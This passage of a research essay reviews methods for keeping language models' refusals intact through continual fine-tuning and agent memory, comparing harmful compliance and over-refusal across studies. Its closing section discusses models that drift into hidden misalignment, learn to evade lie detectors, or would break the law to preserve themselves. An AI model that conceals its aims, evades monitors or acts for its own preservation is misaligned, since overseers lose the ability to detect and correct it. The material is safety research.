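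When Mistral was trained with replay and distillation combined, changing the mix to equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples reduced over-refusal from 58.8% to 48.0% in one task order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in another. Harmful compliance rose from 8.3% to 13.8% in the first order and from 6.7% to 7.9% in the second.

### Distillation keeps the starting model's faults

Distillation kept each model close to the version it copied, as its formula is designed to do. Mistral carried out about half of the harmful requests at release and nearly half after three updates with distillation. Llama still refused three-quarters of the hard harmless prompts.

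The researchers had stored only harmful requests that the released model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so the stored examples didn't contain these faults. Copying the model's scores on 500 well-handled examples was apparently enough to preserve its behaviour on other requests too, including the ones it handled badly.

A developer that wants to rely on distillation should therefore correct the model before release. *Unforgotten Safety* did this with Llama-2-7B, training it on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with answers before fine-tuning it on a single task with distillation. Harmful compliance ended at 0.5% to 0.7%, depending on the task. The setup also differed in other ways, including a lower learning rate and only one update, so the better starting model may not explain the whole difference.

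Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the released model as the distillation target in all three updates, so a small loss in one update couldn't become part of the target for the next. But if the company deliberately changes a commitment, distillation toward this fixed target will counteract the change until someone replaces the affected examples.

### Other ways to protect old behaviour

*Unforgotten Safety* compared six methods from research on continual learning. Each model learned one task: maths problems, sentiment labels for film reviews, or code. The table gives harmful compliance (HC) and the score on the new task, both in %:

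| Method | Maths: HC | Maths: score | Sentiment: HC | Sentiment: score | Code: HC | Code: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Distillation on stored safety examples | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
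| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

Distillation, Refresh Learning and A-GEM all use stored safety examples, and they did best. Refresh Learning replays them, with an extra step that makes the model forget unimportant details. A-GEM uses them to check the direction of each training step. If g is the gradient of the task loss and s the gradient of the loss on the stored examples, a negative g · s means that the step would weaken refusals. A-GEM then replaces g with

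g − (g · s / s · s) s,

which removes the conflicting part. This protects refusals completely only if the steps are tiny. A real step also changes the refusal loss through its curvature, which A-GEM doesn't correct for. The harm from one update may be negligible, as in the table, but it could build up over hundreds.

Elastic Weight Consolidation penalizes changes to each weight, with a larger penalty for weights that matter more to the safety training, and it stores no examples. It failed on maths and badly hurt learning on code. MagMax trains normally and then merges the results, keeping for each weight the larger of the changes from safety training and from the task.

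Learning without Forgetting is a form of distillation that uses the new task's prompts and needs no safety data. When 10% of the maths training data was harmful, a model trained this way refused only 3.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 14.4% after distillation on stored safety examples. Harmful compliance was similar for the two methods. But when the harmful share rose to 20%, harmful compliance with Learning without Forgetting rose from 2.7% to 55.6%. With stored examples, it was only 4.8% even at a harmful share of 30%. An agent that learns from users can't count on clean data, so this sensitivity to harmful examples is a serious weakness.

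### Leaving out the examples that do the damage

Bach and colleagues found that training examples with large gradients weaken refusals most, so their method skips them. For each batch, it discards examples with unusually high or low loss, calculates the gradient of each remaining example, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest in size to the median.

The team tried this on their sequence of four tasks. The figures are harmful compliance, averaged over the versions after each update:

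| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random fifth | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| The fifth with middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Penalty for leaving the released model's outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |

Training on less data accounts for nearly half of the improvement on Llama but much less of it on Qwen2.5, and the rest comes from which examples were selected. Task scores stayed about the same on Llama and rose on the other two models. Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients instead lowered harmful compliance further, to between 3.0% and 13.3%, but also reduced task scores by one or two points.

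The penalty in the last row resembles distillation but barely helped, probably because none of these methods used safety examples. Without them, the penalty discouraged changes to the model's outputs on maths and medical questions, where the outputs had to change anyway, but not on harmful requests. It may also have been too weak.

Sample selection doesn't need a list of harmful requests, which makes it attractive for harms that nobody has thought of. It made training take about 50% longer. The examples it skips tend to have very short answers, so it could be a poor choice for an agent that sorts complaints into one-word categories. Bach and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so the drop in compliance with harmful requests could have come with more needless refusals.

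### Projecting weight changes

SafeLoRA, a method from 2024, edits a model's weights after fine-tuning. For each block of weights, the developer subtracts the pretrained version from the safety-trained one. The difference, V, contains the directions in which instruction and safety training moved the model. The developer then calculates a projection P = VVᵀ/‖V‖ and replaces the fine-tuning update ΔW with PΔW wherever the two differ enough. This keeps mainly the part of the update that lies along those directions.

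Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied this method to the adapters they had already trained only on tasks. On Llama, harmful compliance fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but over-refusal on the hard prompts rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. The model's threshold for refusing had dropped, but it was no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, as measured by d′, which fell from about 1.5 to 1.0.

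On Mistral the same setting did not help, and the rate rose from 69.6% to 72.4%. In a separate run that projected every block, the rate fell from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the released model's 52.1%. Like distillation, projection seems at best to bring a model back toward its starting point. Nobody checked how well the model still performed the three tasks after projection, and projecting every block might have removed much of what it had learned.

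### Repairs for agents with memories

Deleting an agent's memories can restore its refusals. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents with faulty memories, found that harmful compliance dropped substantially when the agents ran without those memories. But a company that deletes the memories also loses what the agent learned.

A simpler repair is to add an instruction. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as reference only, it regained a little over a quarter of the refusals it had lost and still solved 60.0% of ordinary software problems, the same as before. The instruction is worth using, although it leaves most of the problem unsolved.

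Other models respond less well. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested prompt-based repairs on agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance after misleading memories had changed their behaviour. In customer service and medicine, harmful compliance fell by at most 30%. Qwen3-max and Grok-4 still gave the unsafe response in every customer service case, and some models did worse with the repair than without it.

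The developer can also change what the memory contains. Zhao and colleagues let agents learn from 50 harmful tasks as well as harmless ones, and controlled which outcomes the agents could store. Storing only cases where the agent had carried out the harmful task made later behaviour steadily less safe. Storing refusals largely prevented the rise in harmful compliance, even when the memory also held some harmful successes. With refusals stored, however, GPT-4o succeeded noticeably less often on harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as over-refusal, which is plausible, but refusals could also have displaced more useful notes among the few that the agent retrieves.

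A memory that contrasts harmful cases with harmless ones might avoid this problem. *Membrane* (2026) adds such a memory to a guard, a separate model that screens requests. On two outside sets of harmless prompts, the memory cut false refusals by more than 40%, while the guard blocked about the same share of plainly harmful requests (89.5% without the memory and 89.7% with it). The researchers froze the memory during this test, so the result doesn't show whether the guard would stay reliable as its memory grew. A guard also leaves the agent unchanged, so harm that the guard misses still gets through.

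### A little character training before each release

Replay and the other methods protect particular responses, while character training aims at broader traits, such as honesty, that should carry over to situations the developer didn't foresee. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies could require character training throughout deployment, with a small amount each day before the updated model goes back to users.

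The essay discusses this in one sentence and cites a 2026 protocol by Jackson and others, apparently their article on Cursor's coding model. That article describes the model's frequent releases but no character training. The extra training would fit just before the tests that each new version goes through, but nobody seems to have tried it.

The closest evidence comes from a single round of training. OpenAI wrote realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering that test whether a model stays honest, open to correction and concerned for human welfare under pressure. It then mixed a small amount of this material into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on a range of related behaviours and later resisted harmful fine-tuning better, though OpenAI hasn't isolated the cause. If the effect holds up, thorough character training before release might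 reduce the need for daily repairs.

Some arithmetic shows what daily repairs could achieve. Suppose each day's learning costs δ percentage points of refusals, and the character training then restores a share r of everything lost so far. The loss settles at

δ(1 − r)/r.

If the system loses 0.2 points a day (δ) and training restores half of the accumulated loss each day (r), the remaining loss never exceeds 0.2 points. If training restores only a tenth, the remaining loss levels off at 1.8 points. Without repair, it would reach 73 points in a year. Even weak correction can therefore limit erosion, provided it repairs every kind of loss. If 5% of each day's loss is of a kind that the training doesn't repair, that part adds up to about 3.7 points over the year.

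### How many updates the experiments covered

| Method | Longest test | Did the test measure over-refusal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay, distillation, or both | 3 updates | Yes |
| SafeLoRA | 3 updates, with projection added afterwards | Yes |
| Leaving out large gradients | 4 updates | No |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 4 updates | No |
| Learning without Forgetting | 1 update | Yes |
| A-GEM, Refresh Learning, MagMax | 1 update | No |
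| Memories as reference only | One check after the learning | No, only coding success |
| Refusals stored as experience | Repeated checks as the memory grew | Indirectly, through task success |
| Daily character training | None | No |

At Cursor's fastest pace, four updates take 20 hours. The SafeLoRA test covered three updates, but it is weaker than it looks because each adapter was trained from a model without projection. In real use, the second update would start from the projected model and might turn out differently.

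SafeAnchor combines replay with projection and a constraint on the model's outputs, and it uses a fixed threshold to decide when to start a round of safety training. Its developers also tested it on sequences of subjects. Combining methods makes sense because sample selection reduces the damage and replay repairs some of what remains, but someone would have to measure how much over-refusal the combination causes.

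Replay with well-matched harmless examples, plus distillation from a sound released version, looks like the best first choice for most companies. These methods have the most evidence on both kinds of error, and they increase the training data by only about a tenth. The stored examples should change from time to time, or the model may learn only those 500.

### Could correction select for problems that tests miss?

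Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, consider a more worrying possibility, in which an AI system's aims sometimes drift away from what its developer intended and the developer corrects every case it detects. After enough rounds of correction, the problems that remain are mostly the ones the tests can't find.

For example, say 10% of a company's sound agents go wrong each month, and tests catch nine out of ten of those, which the company replaces with sound agents. The other 1% of the sound agents become hidden failures each month. After a year, about 11% of all the agents have gone wrong undetected, and after five years about 45%, even though the company replaced every failure it found.

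Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how readily they drifted. Correction also removed the agents that drifted fastest, which slowed the loss. It grew only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so about as much was lost between rounds 10 and 100 as between rounds 100 and 1,000. The absolute size of the loss depended on how many agents were very stable at the start.

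Training a model against a lie detector can remove the faults the detector finds, but it can also change the model so that the detector misses them. In a second simulation, with only four adjustable numbers, each correction did a little of both. The detector increasingly overstated how well the system was aligned while real faults accumulated. This stopped when evading detection also made the system sufficiently worse at its work. A good detector would therefore rely on something the model needs to perform well.

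The main reply is that hidden misalignment is also a very specific state. Random changes to a model should usually make it worse in obvious ways, and there is no clear reason for them to produce a system that has bad aims and conceals them. The argument holds only if such systems far outnumber sound ones and training can reach them gradually without a loss of performance. Nobody has tested either assumption. One reader of the essay added that damage to a model's later training would probably return it to its pretrained behaviour, which may be incoherent or harmful but isn't a secret plan. The results on lost refusals fit that view better.

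There is little direct evidence. Clymer and colleagues cite work by Cundy and others in which training against lie detectors made the detectors less effective. Clymer and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on harmless instructions and found little change in its willingness to break the law to preserve itself. GPT-4o-mini became worse and then better again, which they couldn't explain. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false or harmless in practice, at least for current systems, but that more capable systems might be different.

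The problem can also arise in a more ordinary way, without concealment. Suppose every update weakens ten kinds of refusal by 0.2 points each, and the developer tests and repairs only eight of them. After 100 updates, the tests show no loss, but the other two kinds have each fallen by 20 points. How likely this is depends on how well repairs carry over to kinds of refusal that weren't tested. They carried over well in the three-task experiment, where replay cut Mistral's harmful compliance on three further sets of harmful requests from 36–43% at release to 2% or less. But those were all direct requests for text, so a repair might not stop an agent from falsifying a record during an ordinary task.

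The developer can check whether the repairs spread to other kinds of harm by leaving some kinds out of the repair training. The bike-rental company could train its agent on examples about fees and consent records, and use the cases about injury risks only for testing. If the agent keeps its commitments on fees and records but starts to conceal injury risks, the repairs are not spreading, and the company shouldn't be reassured by good scores on the harms it trains against.
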